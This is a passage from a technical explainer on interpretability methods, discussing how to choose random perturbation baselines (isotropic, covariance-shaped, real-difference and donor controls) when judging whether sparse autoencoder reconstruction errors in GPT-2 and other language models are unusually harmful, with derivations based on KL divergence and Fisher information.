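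He tried several replacements for the original activation, to separate the effect of the error's direction from that of its length.

| Replacement | What it keeps fixed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | – | High |
| Reconstruction rescaled to the original length | The reconstruction's direction | Slightly higher |
| Random point at distance $\varepsilon$ | Distance from the original | Much lower, but not negligible |
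| Random point at the same angle from the original (two versions, with different lengths) | Cosine similarity to the original | About the same as at distance $\varepsilon$ |
| Original rescaled to the reconstruction's length | The original direction | Almost zero |

SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but the last row shows that this alone does not explain their effect on the model's predictions. When Gurnee shortened the original activation by the same amount but kept its direction, the predictions hardly changed, probably because GPT-2 normalizes an activation's length before passing it to each sublayer.

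It may seem odd that restoring the correct length made the reconstruction slightly worse. If the reconstruction lies at an angle $\theta$ to $x$ and has length $r$, its squared distance from $x$ is

$$r^2 - 2r\lVert x \rVert\cos\theta + \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

which is smallest at $r = \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$. A vector that points in a slightly wrong direction is closest to the original when it is slightly too short. Stretching it to full length moves it further away, and Gurnee gave this larger distance as the reason for the extra damage.

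The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of random points at the same distance, depending on the layer. They also raised cross-entropy loss by 2 to 4 times as much, so the result didn't depend on counting probability changes among wrong tokens. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted upward, so the higher averages weren't due to just a few extreme tokens.

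Gurnee called the errors "pathological". He proposed that researchers report the KL divergence for both the SAE and the random baseline as a standard evaluation, and try to train SAEs that close the gap between the two.

The gap was smaller for a second family of SAEs, trained on the combined outputs of the attention heads in each layer. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE's errors did slightly less damage than random ones. The change in length also accounted for more of the difference. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream. That explains why the damage would be smaller but doesn't fully explain the smaller ratio, since the random displacement was also confined to one layer's output.

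### Single positions and repeated draws

Altering every position at once may make the comparison unfair. The random displacements are independent, but an SAE may make similar errors throughout a text, for example by repeatedly leaving out the same feature. Attention heads take weighted averages over positions. If a head averages equally over $n$ positions, independent errors of length $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel and leave an average error of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ (about $0.18\,\varepsilon$ for 32 positions), whereas identical errors leave the full $\varepsilon$. An SAE could therefore look much worse than the baseline even if none of its individual errors were in an unusually harmful direction.

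To check this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at position 32 and measured the KL divergence there and at later positions, averaged over 16,000 texts. All the replacements did less damage than before, but the gap remained. At positions 32 and 33, the SAE's KL divergence was more than twice that of the random baseline in every layer, except at position 33 in layer 11. Correlated errors may add to the gap when every position changes, but they can't be the main cause.

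Gurnee also tested individual tokens. He took the layer 6 activation at position 48 in a text, drew 500 random points at distance $\varepsilon$ from it, and measured the KL divergence for each. He then calculated how many standard deviations the SAE's KL divergence was from the mean of the 500, and repeated this for other texts. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, but many others were far more harmful than nearly all the random points. So an average ratio of 3, for example, does not mean that a typical reconstruction is three times as harmful as noise.

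He couldn't find a simple rule for which tokens would have large gaps. Across all tokens, frequency had almost no correlation with the gap. The tokens with the largest average gaps did look rare, which suggested that the SAE had seen too few examples of them. But averages over a few occurrences are noisy, so rare tokens turn up at both ends of any such ranking. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in some contexts seem to be consistently hard for SAEs to reconstruct.

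One researcher replied with a partial replication that found conflicting results. It covered the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and matched the random points by cosine similarity instead of distance. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the random perturbation gave a KL divergence of about 2.6, more than five times the SAE's 0.46.

The researcher thought both results were correct. The SAE in the replication was less accurate than Gurnee's, so the matching random perturbation was larger, and this layer is unusually sensitive to large perturbations. SAEs might then do worse than noise when their reconstructions are close to the original and better when they are far from it. If so, the ratio partly depends on the SAE's accuracy, and a less accurate SAE could get a better ratio. The replication didn't cover the residual stream, where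 Gurnee's gap was largest. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later reproduced that gap with several SAEs of different sparsity.

### Lindsey's test of feature directions

A month after Gurnee's results, Jack Lindsey used random perturbations for a different purpose, to test whether the model itself uses the features that an SAE finds. His experiment appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary findings from the company's interpretability team. If the model does use these features, changing one should affect the output more than an arbitrary change of the same size.

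Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled tokens on which it was active and multiplied its amount by either 0 or 2. In the notation used earlier, where $f_i$ is the amount of a feature and $d_i$ its direction, the two edits are

$$\text{ablation: } x - f_i d_i, \qquad \text{doubling: } x + f_i d_i.$$

Both move the activation by a distance of $f_i$, in opposite directions. Lindsey measured the average increase in the model's loss and compared it with the increase from random perturbations of similar size.

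Lindsey concluded that SAE features are "high-leverage 'levers'" for influencing the model's output, though he called the results preliminary. He also warned that isotropic noise was arguably a weak baseline. Activations probably vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may largely ignore the low-variance directions. SAE features are likely to lie in the more important directions simply because training fits them to real activations. He therefore added a stronger baseline and some more structured perturbations. According to *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), he did not try directions that lead from one real activation to another, or combinations of several SAE directions.

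As Lee and Heimersheim point out, ablating features did far more damage than doubling them. Sensitivity to the feature's direction can't be the whole reason, because both edits move the activation the same distance along the same line. For a small displacement $\delta$, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Reversing $\delta$ changes the sign of the first term and leaves the second alone. If a feature is helping the model predict the next token, removing it raises the loss through the first term, while doubling it lowers the loss.

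For isotropic noise, the first term averages to zero because every direction is as likely as its opposite. Comparing an ablation with noise therefore reflects both the model's sensitivity to the direction and the loss of information the model was using at that moment. Doubling a feature removes no information, so it tests sensitivity somewhat more cleanly.

Later evidence on feature directions is mixed. Lee and Heimersheim added features to GPT-2's layer 6 activations in texts where those features were inactive, which also avoids removing information. These features affected the output more than isotropic noise did. But *Finding features in transformers* reports that SAE directions behaved much like random ones in several models. In that paper, a direction computed from the difference between average activations on English and Mandarin text produced a response at much smaller distances than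 SAE directions did. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but Lindsey's result may not hold for language models in general.

### Why one baseline gave good news and bad news

Lindsey and Gurnee both found that a displacement produced by an SAE affects the model more than isotropic noise of the same length. Lindsey's result seemed encouraging for SAEs because Lindsey moved activations along directions that the SAE had identified as features, so a large effect suggested that the model uses them. Gurnee's result seemed discouraging because Gurnee moved activations along the SAE's errors, so a large effect suggested that the SAE had left out or distorted something important.

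Both comparisons would come out this way if isotropic noise had unusually little effect on the model's output. Gurnee listed this explanation first and gave an example. Suppose the activation space has 1,000 dimensions, but nearly all activations lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, and the other 500 dimensions have little effect on the output. About half of a random displacement's squared length would then fall in those other dimensions.

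The size of the resulting gap is easy to calculate. For small displacements, KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. With suitably chosen axes, it is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j\,\delta_j^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the model's sensitivity along axis $j$. An isotropic displacement of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions has an average $\delta_j^2$ of $\varepsilon^2/d$ along every axis, so its expected KL divergence is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average sensitivity. In Gurnee's example, let the sensitivity be 1 along each of the 500 axes that matter and 0 along the rest. The average is then 0.5, and any displacement that stays inside the subspace does twice the damage of isotropic noise.

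Both kinds of SAE displacement would stay inside the subspace. The activation lies there, and so does the reconstruction if the SAE has learned the data reasonably well, so the difference between them does too. The same is true of a displacement along a learned feature. Even a random direction within the subspace would score 2. It would look like a direction with special influence on the model's output in Lindsey's experiment, and like a pathological error in Gurnee's.

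If the model used only a fraction $p$ of the dimensions, and used those equally, the ratio would be $1/p$. To produce Gurnee's range of 2.2 to 4.5, GPT-2 small would have to use between 171 and 349 of its 768 dimensions. Real sensitivities vary more smoothly, and the approximation fails for large displacements, but a gap of this size could occur even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.

Other researchers raised the same objection as soon as Gurnee published. One guessed that noise of the same length as the error was somehow an unfair comparison, and thought this more likely than SAEs being fundamentally broken. Another argued that Gurnee's result was tentative evidence for SAEs, because small errors along the directions the model uses should do more harm than noise spread over all directions. Gurnee replied that this would make nearly every reconstruction worse than almost all the random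 points, but many reconstructions had been about average.

The isotropic test is also an unreliable way to check whether squared error is a good substitute for damage, even though the squared error used in SAE training penalizes a displacement of length $\varepsilon$ equally in every direction. In the 500-dimensional example, squared error ranks the damage perfectly among reconstructions inside the subspace, which are the only ones a reasonable SAE would return. The ratio is still 2, because most of the random points lie outside the subspace.

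Isotropic noise is still a useful control for the claim that any perturbation of a given size would have the same effect. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* uses it to test whether a direction of the same magnitude can produce an effect without carrying the relevant information. Testing whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful is harder, because the random perturbations must also point in directions that affect the model about as much as those in which activations normally vary. When Lee and Heimersheim drew them that way, the baseline's KL divergence came much closer to the SAE's, though how much closer varied by layer.

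## Choosing the direction of the random perturbation

An isotropic perturbation spreads its length evenly over all directions, including many in which real activations hardly vary. Researchers have tried several alternatives, and the choice can determine whether an SAE's error looks unusually harmful or unremarkable by comparison. A short calculation shows why for small displacements.

### How curvature sets the damage

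Let $p$ be the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $q(\delta)$ its distribution after someone adds $\delta$ to one activation. The KL divergence between them is zero at $\delta = 0$. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) includes a short proof that its gradient there is also zero:

$$-\sum_y p_y \nabla \log q_y = -\sum_y \nabla q_y = -\nabla \sum_y q_y = 0$$

The first step holds because $q = p$ at that point, and the last because probabilities always sum to one. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

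$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_y p_y\, g_y\, g_y^\top$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the activation, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top F v$, and moving the activation a distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ produces a KL divergence of about $\varepsilon^2/2$ times this curvature.

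*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same approximation through the logits:

$$F = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right)J$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, so $J\delta$ lists the change in each token's logit. Multiplying out the expression shows that the KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In the earlier example, "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a displacement lowers the logit of "coffee" by 0.1 and raises that of "cocoa" by 0.1, the variance is 0.0036 and the predicted divergence is 0.0018 nats, which matches the exact value to two digits. If a displacement raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the output probabilities don't change.

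The formula needs only first derivatives, even though the network is highly nonlinear, because the network's own curvature enters the calculation multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero at the starting point (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026). The quadratic term is therefore exact, and the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the displacement's length. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared the formula with measured divergences for small perturbations in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a median ratio of 1.000. An SAE's error may be too long for the approximation to hold, so the averages below are more useful for explaining the effect of direction than for predicting any particular measurement.

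### Averaging over random directions

For random $\delta$, the expected value of $\delta^\top F \delta$ is $\mathrm{tr}(F\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top])$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An isotropic displacement of length $\varepsilon$ has $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = \varepsilon^2 I/d$ in $d$ dimensions, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A covariance-shaped displacement has approximately $\varepsilon^2\,\Sigma/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of real activations. The expected damage is therefore

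$$\text{isotropic: } \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2d} \qquad\qquad \text{covariance-shaped: } \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Both are $\varepsilon^2/2$ times an average curvature. The isotropic average weights every direction equally, while the covariance-shaped average weights each by how much activations vary along it.

In a hypothetical space of 100 dimensions, ten directions have curvature 10 and variance 9, and the other 90 have curvature 0.1 and variance 1. An SAE's error in this space has length $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and causes a KL divergence of 0.020.

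| Random displacement | Average curvature | Expected KL | SAE's error relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1.09 | 0.0055 | 3.7 times as harmful |
| Covariance-shaped | 5.05 | 0.025 | 0.8 times as harmful |
| Isotropic within the ten sensitive directions | 10 | 0.050 | 0.4 times as harmful |

The SAE's error is the same in every row. About 39% of its squared length lies in the ten sensitive directions, compared with 10% for isotropic noise and 50% for covariance-shaped noise.

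The last row shows the risk of choosing a baseline by its effect on the output. Noise confined to the most sensitive directions will make almost any error look mild by comparison. The covariance matrix is a safer basis for the choice because a researcher can compute it from activations alone.

The covariance-shaped baseline is higher only if the later layers tend to be more sensitive along the directions in which activations vary more. That is plausible for a trained model, but it has to be measured. If curvature were unrelated to variance, the two formulas would give the same value.

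A more basic objection to isotropic noise is that it also depends on the choice of coordinates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* points out that an invertible change of coordinates in a hidden layer, with a compensating change downstream, leaves all the model's predictions the same. For example, if we stretched the activations along some directions and undid the stretch in the next step, the model would behave identically, but "equally likely to point anywhere" would describe a different set of displacements. Such a change leaves $\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)$ the same, because $F$ shrinks wherever $\Sigma$ grows, but it changes the length $\varepsilon$, so covariance-shaped noise of matched length removes only part of the dependence on coordinates.

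### Quiet directions and isotropic noise

Gurnee's thought experiment assumed that half of the dimensions had little effect on the output. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) provide some evidence from a real model, Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. They estimated the map from small changes in an activation at layer 12 or 20 to the resulting changes in the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over token positions. They then ranked directions by how strongly this average map transmits them. The top 1,536 directions span what they call the live subspace, and the remaining 768 span the quiet subspace.

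Deleting the quiet part of every activation at layer 12 still left 95% of the loss recovered, relative to zero ablation, and doing so at layer 20 instead left 92%. Simple classifiers given only a few coordinates did about as well on the live part as on the full activation, or better.

Isotropic noise puts a third of its squared length into the quiet subspace. If the quiet directions had no effect and all live directions were equally sensitive, an error that stayed in the live subspace would do 1.5 times the damage of isotropic noise. Gurnee's ratios for the residual stream are all larger than this, though they come from a different model. But transmission strength also falls off quickly within the live subspace, so the true ratio could be larger than 1.5.

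The quiet directions still matter, however. Deleting them lost 5–8% of the gap between the ablated and intact models, while replacing the full activation with a reconstruction from the study's new type of SAE lost only 1–3%. Adding the exact quiet part back to an SAE's reconstruction of the live part raised the score from 89–94% to 99%.

The ranking can also miss directions that matter, because it averages the transmission over contexts before measuring its strength. A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the rest may therefore appear to do nothing. $F$ avoids this cancellation by squaring the effect before averaging. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues warn that a quiet direction may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers. Their result supports the claim that isotropic noise is too mild, but it does not justify a baseline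 that excludes the quiet subspace altogether.

### Lee and Heimersheim's five directions

Lee and Heimersheim compared five ways to choose the direction of the perturbation, mostly at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Below, $x$ is the activation they altered, $r$ is a real activation from another token, and $c$ is an artificial activation drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

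| Name in the paper | Direction | Subtracts $x$? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any, with equal probability | No |
| Cov-random difference | $c - x$ | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | $c_1 - c_2$ | No |
| Real difference | $r - x$ | Yes |
| Real mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | No |

Despite their similar names, the cov-random mixture is a covariance-shaped perturbation and the real mixture is a real-difference perturbation. In every case, the researchers scaled the direction to unit length and then multiplied it by the desired distance.

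Their argument for using differences relies on the assumption behind SAEs that an activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and leaves a combination of features. Some of these features have negative coefficients, which the model may never produce, so even a perturbation based on the difference between two real activations isn't entirely natural.

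Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. The SAE errors again did more damage than isotropic noise, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared the errors with covariance-shaped and real-difference noise. At layer 6, SAEs with different levels of sparsity produced nearly the same average KL divergence as covariance-shaped noise. They concluded that the errors no longer looked pathological.

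The conclusion is less certain at other layers, where the gap between the baselines and the SAE's result varied considerably. Daniel (2024), in a forum version of the same work, suggests that the cause could be the covariance-shaped baseline, the SAEs, or something peculiar to certain layers. Results also varied between tokens, and the new baselines' advantage over isotropic noise was less clear for individual perturbations than on average. Gurnee had found that many reconstructions were far more harmful than nearly all random points, and comparing averages can't show whether those reconstructions are still extreme relative to the new noise.

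The two new baselines had almost identical effects at layer 6, which the quadratic formula may explain. The difference between two independent real activations has covariance $2\Sigma$, and so does the difference between two Gaussian ones. If only the average squared length is fixed, small displacements therefore cause the same expected damage in both baselines, even if the real activations are far from Gaussian. The expected damage can differ if every draw is rescaled to the same length, or if the displacements are too long for the quadratic approximation to hold.

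Changing the baseline also weakened Lindsey's encouraging result about feature directions. The features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some SAEs' features had more effect than covariance-shaped noise, and others had less. SAEs that use fewer features per token had more influential features, but Daniel notes that these features may align better with high-variance directions. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output instead of, or in addition to, reconstruction accuracy, did not have more influential features than ordinary SAEs.

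### What subtracting the original activation does

Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier moved GPT-2's activations toward other activations, both real and artificial. Lee and Heimersheim consider this an unfair baseline for SAE errors because the direction contains $-x$. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to a target $r$ gives

$$x + t(r - x) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,r$$

Moving an activation toward another token's activation replaces a fraction of the original with the same fraction of the target. Real activations at layer 6 are about 82 units apart on average, so a displacement of 8.2 units typically replaces a tenth of the token's own content with a tenth of the other token's.

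How much of the displacement is removal? Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and write

$$r - x = (r - \mu) - (x - \mu)$$

For two unrelated tokens, the two parts have the same average squared length and are perpendicular on average, so about half of the total squared length comes from erasing what distinguishes the token from the mean.

In the experiments, directions that subtracted $x$ did more damage on average than those that didn't, whether the target was real or artificial. Daniel found the same pattern at layer 2, but the difference there was minimal when damage was measured instead by the distance between the altered and original activations at layer 11.

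If the model's sensitivity were unrelated to the token it was processing, removing $x - \mu$ would do no more damage on average than adding another token's deviation from the mean. For small displacements, the extra damage therefore implies that the later layers are especially sensitive to the features already present. One possible mechanism is that an active neuron passes on a small change in its input, whereas an inactive neuron mostly doesn't.

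Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving toward a real activation did more damage than moving toward an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this, but the gap almost vanished when they used directions that didn't subtract $x$. They infer that subtracting $x$ influenced the earlier result. The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because the directions toward real and artificial activations both include it. Perhaps removing a token's content does more damage when a coherent alternative replaces it.

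### How much of an SAE's error is subtraction

One could object to Lee and Heimersheim that the SAE error, $\hat{x} - x$, also subtracts $x$, so the harsher baselines might be the fair ones. They write only that SAE errors do not necessarily involve the original activation. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the subtraction remains after the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds most of $x$ back.

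Measure activations from their mean, so that $x$ now stands for the token's own content, and split the error into a part along $-x$ and a remainder:

$$e = -\beta x + r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \cdot x] = 0$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, which is $\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$. If lengthening or shortening all the reconstructions by a common factor couldn't reduce the squared error, then $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot \hat{x}] = 0$. Because $x = \hat{x} - e$, it follows that $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot x] = -\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2$, and so $\beta = u$. The part along $-x$ then accounts for

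$$\frac{\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{u^2}{u} = u$$

of the error's squared length. The more accurate the SAE, the smaller this share.

Delisle and Tan evaluated two public SAEs for GPT-2 that leave 15% and 18% of the variance unexplained. By this calculation, about 15–18% of the SAEs' squared error comes from removing the token's own content, compared with about half for a displacement toward another activation. The reply is therefore partly right, but perturbing in directions that subtract $x$ would overcorrect.

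Shrinkage makes the reply stronger. Suppose the reconstructions are too short by a further factor $s$. The share along $-x$ becomes

$$\frac{\left(1 - s(1 - u)\right)^2}{1 - (1 - u)(2s - s^2)}$$

With $u = 0.15$, shortening the reconstructions by 10% raises the share from 15% to 35%. Gurnee's SAEs were trained with a sparsity penalty that shrinks reconstructions, so the share in his test may be well above 15%.

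One could match the SAE's error more closely by estimating $\beta$ for the SAE, giving the random displacement the same component along $-x$, and filling the rest of the length with real-difference noise. This would test whether the rest of the error is unusually harmful. But if the SAE does its damage by weakening the token's content, this baseline would weaken it too, and the comparison would miss that harm. Using real-difference noise both with and without the extra component would separate the two effects.

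### When one direction holds most of the variance

A drawback of covariance-shaped noise is that if one direction holds nearly all the variance, the baseline mostly measures the model's sensitivity to that direction. This happens because the expected damage is an average over directions, weighted by variance.

This is normal in the middle layers of many language models. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks (tokens that attract attention regardless of the text's content). When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the top direction's share of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer fell from about 97% to 3.9%.

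A Gaussian distribution fitted to all the tokens spreads this variance over every draw. Before rescaling, about 97% of the noise's total squared length lies along the top direction. Rescaling each draw to length $\varepsilon$ lowers the average share to about 80%, because it stretches the draws that had only a small component along that direction. By contrast, Delisle and Tan report that less than 0.3% of their SAEs' squared error lies along the top direction.

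The distortion can make the SAE's error look either more or less harmful relative to the noise. In the invented example above, we could add one direction that holds 97% of the total variance and rescale every draw. If that direction's curvature is 0.1, the expected KL divergence falls from 0.025 to about 0.005, and the SAE's error looks about four times as harmful as the noise. If its curvature is 10, the expected divergence rises to about 0.045, and the same error looks less than half as harmful as the noise.

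It isn't clear which case applies to GPT-2. Replacing the component along the top direction with its overall average raises the loss by 0.80 nats, but replacing it with its average at the same token position raises the loss by only 0.004. So the loss depends mostly on how this component differs between the first position and the others. Neither edit measures the effect of noise pushing an ordinary token a distance $\varepsilon$ along this direction.

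Real-difference noise handles this better. In 128-token texts, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. The differences from those pairs point almost entirely along the top direction, while the others contain little of it. Real-difference noise has the same covariance as Gaussian noise, but the two baselines differ after rescaling.

Leaving out first positions is an easy fix for GPT-2, but not for every model. These are the shares of variance along the top direction that Delisle and Tan measured:

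| Model | All tokens | Without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

For Gemma, excluding all special tokens as well reduces the share to 14.9%. In Pythia and Qwen the dominant direction remains, so the researcher has to remove it from the noise and rescale the rest. Similarly, when Delisle and Tan train SAEs, they first subtract the top direction from the activations, then add it back to the reconstruction. The Llama rows show that even a tokenizer setting can change the covariance used to shape the noise.

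The layer can also change how much of the variance the top direction holds. In Pythia-160M, that direction holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. A comparison across layers would then use very different noise at each one. This might contribute to the variation that Lee and Heimersheim found, if their covariance matrices included first tokens. However, their two baselines agree closely at layer 6, which is some evidence against this explanation at that layer, because such a dominant direction should have made the baselines differ.

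### Borrowed errors and donor activations

Random noise can match the covariance of real displacements and still lack their other structure. A resampled control uses a real displacement from another token or text, so the experimenter doesn't have to model that structure.

For SAEs, the most direct version is to borrow another token's reconstruction error. Compute the error $e_j$ at an unrelated token $j$, rescale it to the length $\varepsilon_i$ of the error at token $i$, and add it to $x_i$:

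$$x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon_i\,\frac{e_j}{\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

The borrowed error comes from the same SAE and has the same general tendencies, but it is unrelated to the content of token $i$. If it does as much damage as the token's own error, and both do more than real-difference noise, then the SAE's errors generally lie in sensitive directions. If the token's own error is clearly worse, the SAE is losing something that matters for this token in particular. Lee and Heimersheim did not try this control, and there may be no published test of it. It takes almost no extra work, since the errors are available once the reconstructions are computed.

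Researchers have used donor controls in other kinds of intervention. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) studied nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores many small subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Each model judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. The researchers used 290 pairs of solutions, with both solutions in a pair addressing the same problem. One solution had a correct step where the other had an error. They replaced the router's scores for one solution with those from the other, at every expert layer and throughout the step, and measured how far the judgment moved toward the label of the solution that supplied the scores.

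They compared this with two controls. One replaced the difference between the two sets of scores with Gaussian noise of the same length at every layer and position. The other took the scores from a different problem with a similar type of error at a similar point. The table shows the average shift in judgment for four of the models, with the controls' values calculated from the reported differences.

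| Model | Paired solution | Noise of equal length | Donor from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.58 | 0.93 | 2.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.21 | 0.29 | 2.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The paired solution had more effect than noise in all nine models, although only barely in OLMoE, where the difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded nine of the pairs. Donors from unrelated problems had a larger effect than the paired solution in the other eight models, and in OLMoE their effects did not clearly differ. The paired solution's advantage over noise therefore doesn't show that its routing carries something specific to that problem, though it could have seemed to if noise had been the only control.

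When Du and colleagues replaced the experts' combined output instead of the router's scores, the paired solution again beat noise in every model but had no clear advantage over a donor.

Neither control shows whether the judgment follows the correctness of the donated step. A replacement that pushed every judgment toward neutral would also produce a positive shift, because correct steps would be judged worse and erroneous steps better. Du and colleagues therefore kept the evaluated solution fixed and compared donors with correct and erroneous steps. The donated step's correctness made a clear difference in only one model when they replaced the router's scores at all layers. It made a clear difference in eight of the nine when they replaced the residual stream at a single layer, so the test could detect such a dependence.

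The unrelated donors may have had a larger effect because their displacements were longer. The researchers matched the noise to the length of the paired displacement but did not do the same for the unrelated donors' displacements, and they caution that donors can differ in magnitude as well as in context and structure.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compared perturbations of equal length. They collected cases in which Qwen3-32B answered a reading-comprehension question correctly in its original wording but got a reworded version wrong, with the answer options in the same order both times. They then shifted the output of one attention layer toward its value for the original wording, which repaired 16 of 37 failures. Shifts of the same length taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random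 directions in none of 148. The 37 failures come from only 23 original questions, but the ordering is clear. The shifts from other questions may have done better than random ones because they carry information about the answer letter or about questions in general.

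## Choosing what to hold equal

Du and colleagues could have removed one doubt about their routing experiment by giving the unrelated donors' displacements the same length as the paired ones. But length is only one quantity a researcher can match, and matching one still lets the others differ.

Let $\delta_t$ be the random displacement at token $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ the length of the reconstruction error there, and $D$ the KL divergence that a splice produces.

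| Held equal | Condition | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Length at each token | $\lVert \delta_t \rVert = \varepsilon_t$ | Angle to the original, length of the resulting vector |
| Total length over the text | $\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2 = \sum_t \varepsilon_t^2$ | The same two, and how the displacement is divided among tokens |
| Angle | $\cos(x_t + \delta_t,\, x_t) = \cos(\hat{x}_t,\, x_t)$ | Distance moved, length of the resulting vector |
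| Length of the resulting vector | $\lVert x_t + \delta_t \rVert = \lVert \hat{x}_t \rVert$ | Distance moved, angle |
| Effect on the output | $D(x + \delta) = D(\hat{x})$ | All the geometry |

### Equal steps and equal angles

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with the original at $(10, 0)$ and the reconstruction at $(6.4, 4.8)$. The error then has length 6. In high dimensions, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so this example uses a perpendicular step to represent a random one.

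| Vector | Coordinates | Distance from original | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $(6.4, 4.8)$ | 6 | 8 | 36.9° |
| Sideways step of equal length | $(10, -6)$ | 6 | 11.7 | 31.0° |
| Equal angle, original length | $(8, -6)$ | 6.3 | 10 | 36.9° |
| Equal angle, reconstruction's length | $(6.4, -4.8)$ | 6 | 8 | 36.9° |

The equal-length step turns the activation less than the reconstruction does, and makes it longer where the reconstruction made it shorter. The last row matches on everything, because the reconstruction's length $r$ and its angle $\theta$ to $x$ together determine its distance from $x$. To draw such a vector in a real model, take a random direction of any kind, remove its component along $x$, scale what is left to a unit vector $u$, and compute

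$$x' = r\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + \sin\theta\; u\right).$$

With $r = \lVert x \rVert$ this is a pure rotation, which moves the activation along a sphere instead of in a straight line.

For small errors, it hardly matters whether random points are matched to the reconstruction by distance or by angle. If a reconstruction has the length that minimizes its error $\varepsilon$, its angle from the activation $x$ satisfies $\sin\theta = \varepsilon/\lVert x \rVert$. A step of length $\varepsilon$ perpendicular to $x$ gives $\tan\theta = \varepsilon/\lVert x \rVert$. When the error is a tenth as long as the activation, the angles are 5.74° and 5.71°. This may be why Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, got about the same KL divergence from both kinds of random points.

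For large errors, the better quantity to match depends on what affects the later layers. GPT-2 normalizes an activation before each sublayer uses it, which favors matching the angle. But it adds the sublayer's output to the unnormalized activation, so lengthening an activation makes everything that later layers add relatively smaller. Matching both avoids this choice, but the noise then shrinks the activation exactly as much as the SAE does, so the comparison can't detect harm from the shrinkage itself. Gurnee's rescaling test suggests there is little such harm in GPT-2.

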